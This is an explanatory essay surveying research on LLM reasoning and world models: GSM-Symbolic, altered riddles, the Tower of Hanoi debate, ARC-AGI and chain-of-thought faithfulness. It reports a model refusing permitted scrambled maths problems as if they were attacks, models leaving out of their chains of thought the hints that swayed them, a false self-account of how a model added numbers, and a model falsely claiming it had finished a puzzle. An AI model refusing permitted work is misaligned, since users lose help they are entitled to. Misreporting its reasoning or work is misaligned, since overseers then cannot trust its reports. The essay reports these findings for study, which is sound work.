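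In this study, the researchers went beyond probing and intervened in the model. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost what Anthropic calls "its higher-order cognitive functions".

This is relevant to world models because the model uses one representation for several purposes. If it had only separate associations, it would need one link from "France" to "Paris" for questions about capitals and an unrelated link to "euro" for questions about money. The orbit network behaved more like that, with a different law for each sample. But a model can represent France without representing how a situation changes, and an active concept can still lead to a wrong conclusion. The J-space findings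 therefore do not conflict with HalluWorld's results on floods and fires.

Most of the evidence comes from the company that built the model, though outsiders have begun to examine it. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose field inspired the study, discussed it with one of its authors while it was being revised, as they describe in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model.

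### Why both sides cite these experiments

Li and colleagues cited Bender and Koller for the view that language models only memorise "surface statistics", and presented Othello-GPT as evidence against it. Sceptics can point to the taxi study. A notice in Communications of the ACM, *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding*, went further, stating that even the best-performing LLMs "don’t form a true model of the world and its rules".

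Both sides can cite these results accurately, because a network can represent part of a domain accurately and still be inconsistent about the rest. Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses that representation to predict moves, so it has a world model in the ordinary sense. This refutes the claim that training on sequences can never produce one. The taxi network trained on shortest routes represents locations fairly well but does not combine them into a consistent map, so accurate prediction does not guarantee a good world model. We cannot infer from either network what all LLMs must be like.

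The main lesson that carries over from the small networks is about testing. A frontier model that answers familiar questions well may still fail after the equivalent of a detour, even if a probe finds the right information inside it. The failure rate has to be measured separately for each model and task. Outsiders can do only part of this testing on the leading commercial models. Vafa and colleagues could not retrain such models for their orbit test or see the token probabilities that their taxi test required, so they relied on prompts and answers.

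## Reworded problems and unfamiliar puzzles

If a model solves a problem but fails when someone changes the names and numbers, it may have memorised the answer, or a pattern that usually leads to it, instead of learning how to solve that type of problem. In their survey, Song, Han and Goodman use the term "robustness failures" for failures after small changes like these. They distinguish them from fundamental failures, which come from how LLMs are built and affect many tasks, and from failures confined to one application. Making a puzzle longer, as in the Tower of Hanoi experiment discussed later, is a different kind of test.

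### Kiwis and other school problems

GSM8K is a benchmark of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. It has been public since 2021, so its questions may be in the training data of later models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. Each template leaves the names and numbers blank and sets conditions for filling them in, for example that the answer must be a whole number. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

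They ran these tests on 25 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, all from 2024 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation of models. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 percentage points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the variants, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and accuracy fell further when the researchers added clauses that required extra steps.

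The best-known result comes from adding clauses that don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the small kiwis still count, but some models subtracted the five and answered 185. Across problems with such clauses, accuracy dropped by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from about 95% to 63%. Including worked examples in the prompt helped little, even when they were examples of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

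The statistics support only part of this. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on a 100-question test has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will differ by about 18 points on average. Chance produces a smaller spread if some questions are much easier than others, but gaps of 12 to 15 points could still be mostly due to chance.

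The difference between originals and variants is harder to dismiss. If each model were equally likely to do better on either set, 21 or more of the 25 would do better on the originals only about once in 2,000 times. This calculation assumes the models' results are independent, but they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would have done better on them. The researchers kept the numbers in similar ranges, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Leaked test questions are the other obvious explanation.

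GPT-4o's drop of about 32 points is far too large to be chance, but it may not be entirely a failure of reasoning. School problems rarely include a number that doesn't matter, so a solver might reasonably look for a use for it. This explanation hardly fits the kiwi problem, but if a problem says that some of the apples in a shop were bruised, a sensible reader might leave them out of the total. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 lose little or no accuracy when the added clause is plainly irrelevant, though they still tend to act on ambiguous clauses.

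### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, April 2026) tested language models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition, with the text distorted in 13 ways but the mathematics unchanged. Some versions reversed the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others alternated the words of two problems, or wrote the text in a "snake" that runs left to right on one line and right to left on the next. The prompt explained how to undo nearly every distortion, and a person with pen and paper could undo them.

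Averaged over the 13 distortions, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Smaller models with openly available weights did much worse, with Qwen3-30B's accuracy falling by 47% and Nemotron-7B's by 53%. Qwen3 scored zero when the researchers alternated the letters of two problems, probably because this breaks up the familiar tokens in which the model receives text. Gemini also had trouble with some layouts, scoring 99% on the 2024 problems when the snake ran horizontally but 65% when it ran up and down the columns.

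Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. The refusals are almost no evidence of whether Claude can solve the problems, but for a user who needs an answer, a refusal is as much a failure of reliability as a mistake in algebra.

The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the 32,000-token limit, so some models may have run out of tokens while unscrambling. A second experiment avoided this by giving the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All five open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew, while the leading commercial models declined less. In the open models that the researchers examined internally, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in the middle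 and late layers went to the earlier, irrelevant problems.

The small drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini are evidence against the idea that the best models depend on familiar wording. They are weaker evidence against memorisation, because a model could unscramble a 2024 competition question and then recall the answer. To rule this out, testers have to change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong.

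### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, took 30 riddles from the internet and altered each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay. Nine models answered every original and altered riddle ten times, and 100 adults at Princeton each answered six items on paper.

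To measure memorisation, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of the words of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. The last column of the table shows how often the model's continuation matched the original almost word for word.

| | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
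| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models looked for a trick that was no longer there in 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This pattern is better evidence of memorisation than the gap in scores, because it links each model's mistakes to the specific riddles it remembered. But memory did not make mistakes inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly.

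The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. The researchers left out eight human answers because the participant already knew the riddle, but did not adjust for whether the models knew it. The altered riddles also still ended with questions such as "How is this possible?", which suggest a trick, but people saw the same wording and mostly weren't misled by it.

A more important limitation is that none of the models used extended thinking, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, so the results apply only to quick answers. Extended thinking might help a great deal, as it did for GPT-5.5 on HalluWorld's chess positions, but this study did not test it.

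### When training for logic goes too far

Thinking at length can change which arguments a model accepts as good. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) examines arguments on which textbook logic and ordinary judgement disagree. For example, the standard logic of obligation allows the inference from "you must be truthful" to "you must be truthful or lie", but most people would reject it. Conversely, "You may have cake or fruit, therefore you may have cake" sounds fine but is formally invalid.

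The researchers gave four reasoning models and three non-reasoning models, all with open weights, 200 short arguments of ten types and asked whether each conclusion followed. The reasoning models were right every time when logic and ordinary judgement agreed, and their answers mostly followed logic when the two disagreed.

Two Qwen3 models show the effect of post-training especially well because both started from the same base model. On arguments that are valid but sound wrong, the reasoning model gave the everyday answer 2.5% of the time, while the non-reasoning model, prompted to work step by step, gave it 66.7% of the time. On arguments that are invalid but sound right, the rates were 40.0% for the reasoning model and 55.4% for the non-reasoning model.

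Telling the models which standard to use worked better for formal logic than for everyday judgement. When told to use strict formal logic, all but one of the models gave the formal answer to more than 90% of the disputed arguments. When told to use everyday judgement, every model gave more everyday answers, and the Olmo reasoning model's share rose from 31% to 75%. But OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still gave the formal answer almost half the time.

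These scores measure agreement with everyday judgement, so a model marked wrong for giving the formal answer has not made an error in logic. The "everyday" labels come from experts and the academic literature, not from a survey of ordinary speakers. But someone who asks a chatbot whether a company's rules allow something usually wants the ordinary reading. The results suggest that training on problems with checkable answers can make a model better at one kind of reasoning and worse at recognising when people want another. Ozeki and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

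### Whether human mistakes excuse the machine

People also get simple problems wrong when an irrelevant detail changes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 LLMs to complete short stories about everyday causes and effects by choosing between two options. In one, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. The soup should get colder, but many people and models said it would get warmer. When the story was about coffee, 79% of people gave the right answer, compared with fewer than 1% when it was about stew.

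People were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Their mistakes were not just lapses of attention, since people in a second group who got a question wrong tended to repeat the mistake when they saw it again, and some wrote justifications for the wrong answer.

The mistakes also followed a similar pattern in people and models. Both did better at working out directions when the story mentioned a distant city than when it mentioned a nearby painting. To find out why, the researchers examined attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier words. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether an object was a painting or a mountain, while others responded mainly to the relation that did matter, such as north or south. In one model, Gemma-4-12B, switching off the first group made the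 answers much less like people's, but switching off the second group had less effect than switching off heads at random. Other open models gave similar results.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and LLMs rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence for LLMs is more direct, because the researchers switched off parts of some models and had no equivalent test for people. The most accurate models also resembled people less, and the researchers could not look inside the commercial ones. As with the kiwis, some of the "errors" may come from reasonably assuming that the details people mention are relevant. If someone mentions a stove in a story about soup, listeners will assume it is heating the soup.

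The study weakens the common argument that LLMs cannot reason because irrelevant details mislead them, since the same argument would show that people cannot reason either. Critics who cite the kiwi problem therefore need to point to some difference between people and LLMs. One is that people did much better than most models on the altered riddles. Another, which Studdiford and Lupyan point out, is that people can step back and notice their mistake, although a model that thinks at length may sometimes do this too.

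A model's wrong answer is no less harmful because a person might have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes also make human checking less useful. If a model and its human checker each get 20% of questions wrong, both will be wrong on 4% of questions when their mistakes are independent. If they always make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on 20%, and the checker will catch none of the model's errors. The 46 models also tended to fail on the same stories, so replacing the human checker with another LLM might not help much.

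### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

Testers can also write new problems instead of rewording old ones. François Chollet, an AI researcher, created ARC-AGI in 2019 as a test on which memorised answers would be of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with one grid in each pair showing the other after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers don't publish the puzzles they use for official scores.

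For several years LLMs did badly on these puzzles, and sceptics often cited them. Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, were still only 3.0% in May 2025 but had reached 92.5% by July 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only solve problems they have seen. However, developers can train models on many similar puzzles, so a puzzle's rule may be new to a model while the format and many of the ideas used to build the rule are familiar.

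ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, changed the format as well. The solver enters a small game without instructions and has to find out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored about 0.5% in March. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

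Both scores belong to the same model and were published on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. In a game, the harness sends the model the current screen, carries out the model's chosen move and controls how much of the earlier play the model sees on its next turn. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and the foundation uses its 62.7% score for comparisons. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text and other information available to it. Games like these produce a long record of moves, and a model that loses track of what it has already tried will repeat its mistakes.

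Someone comparing models from different companies needs the score from the standard harness, since otherwise the comparison also measures the companies' software. A customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's own tools may learn more from the 99.9% score. That score is evidence of capability, and the 37-point gap between the two scores shows how much depends on the harness. The foundation has said it does not claim Astra is AGI.

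### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even a perfect score does not show how a model found its answers. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute examined this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using simpler puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI that each illustrate a basic concept, such as inside and outside. The group asked models for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then compared these with people's answers.

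When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules were often based on superficial features, and they described the intended concept much less often than people did. Suppose the intended rule is to remove the smallest shape, and the smallest shape in every example happens to be blue. The rule "remove the blue shape" would then give the right grid until a puzzle included a large blue shape. Counting correct grids would not show which rule a model had used, just as correct answers to genuine riddles did not reveal the memorisation.

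When the group showed the models pictures instead of text, accuracy dropped sharply. A substantial share of the models' rules still described the right concept, but the models then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and may have underestimated it with pictures.

The study shows why a score such as 92.5% is not enough to establish whether a model has found the intended rules. It covers models from 2025, so it does not show that GPT-6 Astra solved its games through shortcuts. Asking a model to state the rule also helps, but the stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

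## The Tower of Hanoi experiment and the reasoning that models write out

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, each smaller than the one below it. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used it and three other puzzles to test reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking*. The models' accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles were long enough, and the researchers suggested that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (Communications of the ACM), but he also saw a weakness in its argument. Others soon blamed the results on the design of the experiment.

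### Four puzzles and three ranges of difficulty

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because they suspected that models had been trained on the problems in public mathematics tests. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 problems were in their training data. Puzzles also let researchers add steps without changing the rules.

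In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers must swap sides along a single row. In Blocks World, stacks of lettered blocks must be rearranged into a given order. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

Most of the experiments compared a reasoning model with a similar model that writes no chain of thought: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3-mini was included only in experiments that needed just the final answer, because OpenAI does not show its models' chains of thought. All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times without tools, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

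On the easiest puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did at least as well as the reasoning models and wrote much less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium length, but both kinds scored zero on the longest. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

Chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got larger, but became shorter again near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below the token limit. This drop was largest for o3-mini. The researchers also put the solution procedure in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

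### How small errors add up

To move a stack of n disks, a player has to move the top n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the other n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2ⁿ − 1. A single illegal move makes the whole run a failure. If every move has the same chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of a flawless run is that number multiplied by itself once for every move:

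| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would fail most 10-disk runs and practically every 15-disk run, even though its accuracy per move is the same as with 5 disks. Any solver that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't correct them should show a similar collapse. The collapse alone therefore doesn't show that a model stops understanding the puzzle beyond a certain size.

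However, the details of Apple's results don't fit a constant error rate. With 10 disks, Claude's first mistake often came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1%. At that rate, it should have failed more than a quarter of its 5-disk runs, but it solved nearly all of them. It should also have lasted about as long with 12 disks as with 10, because each move would be equally likely to go wrong. Instead, its first mistake with 12 disks sometimes came before move 50, so something about the longer puzzle made even the early moves less reliable.

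Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible explanation. At each step of a repetitive task, a model has to attend to a few relevant tokens and ignore many similar ones. They propose that it does this slightly imprecisely, that the imprecision builds up over the length of the task, and that the model picks a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula simplifies to

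accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r were 0.0001, for example, a model would almost always complete 31 moves, but it would complete 127 moves only 46% of the time and 1,023 moves about 1% of the time. A constant error rate that also gave 46% at 127 moves would give just 83% at 31. The formula thus allows for nearly perfect short runs followed by a steep fall.

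Raju and Netrapalli tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, the disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not help, and the prompt gave a simple rule that determined each move. Accuracy still collapsed, in line with the formula. They conclude that the collapse comes from an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

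The good fit supports their account but doesn't prove it, since a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit data that arose in some other way. Whether we call the problem noise or bad reasoning also matters less than it may seem. A person who understands long division but makes a slip in every long calculation needs different help from someone who never learned the method, but both will give a customer the wrong total.

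### What survives the objections

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Marcus writes in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the reply began as a joke and contained several mathematical errors. Some of its objections are nevertheless correct.

One objection is that the solutions for larger stacks are too long for a model to write out, however well it reasons. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Apple's revised paper drops all stacks of more than 12 disks. But Marcus pointed out in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the limit can't explain the failures at 8 disks, where the solution takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens.

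Lawsen answers that models may cut their solutions short before they reach the limit, and cites an output that ended with a note that the pattern continues. This probably explains some failures and perhaps some of the shortened chains of thought. It doesn't explain illegal moves, the first of which typically came around move 40 or 50 in the 8-disk runs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, found no truncated outputs.

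Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. A boat that holds three people cannot get six or more pairs across under the rules, yet the original experiment included such cases and marked every answer to them wrong. This was a serious mistake, and the revised paper leaves these cases out. But the models also failed with only three pairs, where the solution takes 11 crossings and they typically broke a rule by about the fourth.

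Models' failure on River Crossing with three pairs is hard to explain by the puzzle's size. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the number of possible arrangements of n pairs and a boat as 2²ⁿ⁺¹, which is only 128 for three pairs, and many of those break the rules. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that examples with more than two pairs are rare on the web. If so, how often a model has seen a puzzle may matter more than how many moves the puzzle takes.

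The most debated objection was about programs. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and reports very high accuracy, though from too few trials for a firm estimate. According to The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study*, a team at Pfizer similarly argued that the models had trouble with execution, not thinking, because the test denied them tools.

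Marcus, like Shojaee and colleagues, answers with the example of a maths exam. A student who is asked to integrate by hand can't complain that software would do it instantly, because the teacher wants to know whether the student understands integration. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are also common in textbooks and online, so a model could reproduce one from memory. I think the program does show that the models had access to a correct general method, remembered or worked out, but it doesn't show that they could follow it for 255 moves, which is what Apple measured.

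The finding that supplying a procedure didn't help is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping, because Raju and Netrapalli saw the same collapse on the Tower of Hanoi with a simpler rule. The supplied Tower of Hanoi procedure specifies exactly what to do, although the solver has to keep track of many postponed steps. The Checker Jumping procedure is only a search, in which the solver tries every legal move and goes back after a dead end. Carrying that out by hand can take more work than solving the puzzle, so it is no surprise that the procedure didn't help.

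Marcus raises a practical problem that exists however reasoning is defined. Some models could solve the puzzle with six disks, which gave the impression that they had mastered it, but failed with eight. Nobody could have predicted from the successes where the models would fail, so users have to test each task at each size. Simon Willison, a programmer quoted in Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), cares less about whether LLMs lead to AGI than about whether they are useful once people understand their limits, and someone has to find those limits first.

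### Tests on newer models

Later in 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers in Spain, repeated and extended Apple's main experiments. The Decoder reports that the researchers largely confirmed Apple's observations but disputed its interpretation. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes how a small model, Qwen3-4B without extended thinking, failed with 7 disks. It made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, continued as if that move were legal, and stopped after 63 of the required 127 moves with the statement that all the disks had reached the last peg.

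The models Apple tested are no longer current. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that Apple's results were "wrong". He attributed them to a quirk in the models' training and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. That may be true of the Tower of Hanoi, but there seem to be no published independent tests of the newer models on the puzzle.

There is an independent test of newer models on a different long task. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models 32 rows of zeros and ones. Each row had a label that depended on several hidden rules. The prompt listed the rules found so far, and the model had to find the next one out of 220 possibilities. To do so, it had to work out how each known rule affected each label, cancel those effects and see which new rule explained the remainder. The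 rules were random, so the model couldn't have memorised the answer. Both models in the table used high reasoning effort:

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol without tools | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 without tools | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

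With code, GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times at 255 rules, and four of those failures were server errors. Without tools, its accuracy at that length was no better than a few lucky guesses would give.

This counts against any claim that newer models can carry out a procedure of any length in text, though it doesn't refute Bubeck's narrower claim about Apple's puzzles. With 255 rules and 32 rows, the task requires checking more than 8,000 combinations, which few people could do by hand without a mistake. The researchers also tested only three lengths, so we don't know where between 15 and 127 rules the collapse begins.

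The improvement seems to come from running the code, not just from writing it. In a further experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two small Qwen3 models solve one step with a program, then turned off code execution and gave them the next step. The working program was still in the models' context, and they had three chances to revise their answers, but they were right less than 1% of the time. A developer who wants a model to process long records reliably should therefore let it run code and check that it does. Success on a short example in a chat window is weak evidence that the model can do the full task.

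### What the written steps contribute

Apple's researchers treated the chain of thought as a record of the model's work. They used its length to measure effort and examined where correct and incorrect solutions appeared in it. On easy puzzles, for instance, Claude often wrote the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. Such observations are evidence about the model's reasoning only if the text reflects that reasoning.

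The length of a model's chain of thought is a poor measure of how well it reasons. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the small tasks that websites use to tell people from programs. GPT-6 Astra did best and averaged 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 averaged 24,015 and succeeded 32% of the time. Weaker models wrote nearly as much on easy tasks as on hard ones. A model that writes less on a harder puzzle therefore hasn't necessarily given up.

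Writing out their reasoning can still help models a great deal. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many of 300 logic puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with reasoning switched off. But 35% of requests at that setting failed before returning any answer, so the setting made the model more capable but less reliable. Even the best models solved only 27% of the puzzles when asked directly.

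It is less clear that the benefit comes from the meaning of the text. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study at New York University in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. The network performs a full round of computation for every token it processes, including a dot, and later tokens can draw on the results, so extra tokens allow more calculation even if they have no meaning. One of the researchers, William Merrill, told the magazine that nothing guarantees that a chain of thought is meaningful.

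Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using a different method. When the researchers replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, its performance on a formal reasoning task did not decline. A model they trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote invalid steps and still reached the right solution.

A third group, from Northeastern University and Berkeley, studied leading open reasoning models on maths questions. Between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. This is weaker evidence against the written reasoning than it sounds, because some steps may only repeat earlier work. If someone checks a sum twice, crossing out the second check won't change the total, but the first calculation still produced it.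 The other 40% to 70% of the steps did have some influence.

These experiments show that a chain of thought can help a model without being a sound argument, though it may still be one in some cases. A model can use dots in place of written reasoning on some tasks and still depend on written intermediate results for others, such as adding numbers with many digits. Researchers Quanta spoke to acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not carry over to the newest commercial ones.

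### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains these findings by saying that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed a vast number of worked examples, and the tokens it writes make it more likely to produce text resembling the relevant ones, much as muttering to yourself can bring back a forgotten name. The tokens can do this without describing a line of thought. The model then combines the retrieved material into a plausible answer.

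The hypothesis would explain why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and so supply many successful examples to learn from. It also predicts that a model will fail when a task needs more steps than its training has prepared it for. Kambhampati thinks Apple's researchers found this limit, and that newer models can handle more steps before reaching it, though the improvement is uneven.

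Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at ordinary addition varied so erratically with the length of the numbers that their formula failed completely. When they made the model follow one specific procedure, the formula worked again. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths, which we might expect if it had picked up many examples but no single algorithm.

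But a model cannot retrieve an answer that has never existed. GPT-5.6 Sol found the next random rule in all ten of Koplow and colleagues' shorter tests, and an OpenAI model has proved a result that was previously an open problem. If retrieval explains these successes, the models must be retrieving methods and combining them for new cases. People do much the same when they apply a textbook technique, so this kind of approximate retrieval is hard to distinguish from reasoning. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests a more useful standard in Quanta: an AI system should apply an algorithm reliably, whatever we call the process.

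### Auditing a decision from its written reasons

A model's explanation can also leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which Shojaee and colleagues cite, researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. They then looked at cases in which a model changed its answer to match the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought in only 25% of these cases, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

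Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. The answer was correct, but the account of how the model reached it was false. The model gave this account after it had answered, not as a chain of thought.

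This is unsurprising given how developers train models. A program that checks a sum rewards the answer 95 whatever method produced it, so training can strengthen an internal shortcut that textbooks don't teach. The model learns to explain addition separately, from texts in which people describe carrying. Nothing in this process forces the explanation to match the calculation. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta he doubts that reinforcement learning gives models much incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

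This matters little if someone can check the answer directly. Melanie Mitchell compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, whose predictions are useful although nobody knows exactly how it makes them. But many decisions have no answer that an auditor can look up. Suppose an insurer uses an LLM to assess claims, and the model rejects one with the written reason that the customer reported the damage too late. The report may have been late even if the customer's postcode was the deciding factor. An auditor who read only the explanation would find nothing wrong, and customers from the same area would continue to have claims rejected that the insurer accepts from others.

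The auditor could learn more by changing only the postcode, rerunning the claim several times because the answers vary, and comparing the decisions. Running an on-time claim from the original postcode would also show whether the deadline made any difference. The chain of thought is still worth reading, because any mention of the postcode is a good reason to investigate. The absence of a mention proves very little, since the chains of thought in Anthropic's experiment usually left out the hints.

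Outside auditors may not have the original text, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought. When Bubeck told Quanta that anyone could read how OpenAI's model had found its proof, he meant a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model.

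## Mathematics, from failed olympiad proofs to research results

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how its author found it, so doubts about whether a chain of thought shows a model's real reasoning matter less here than in an insurance decision. In March 2025 leading models failed to prove most olympiad problems. By autumn 2026 OpenAI was publishing claimed solutions to open problems faster than mathematicians could read them.

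### Olympiad proofs marked by hand

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), whose six problems ask school students for full proofs. Models already matched top students on the AIME, an earlier round of the same competition. But AIME answers are numbers, so a model can get one right through a faulty argument. Testing began within hours of the USAMO problems' release, before solutions could enter the training data.

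Each model tried every problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of seven, with credit for partial progress.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 12.6 out of 42 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. The four higher scores need some caution because those models were added late, so the judges did not mark them fully anonymously, and three of the four came out after the problems were public.

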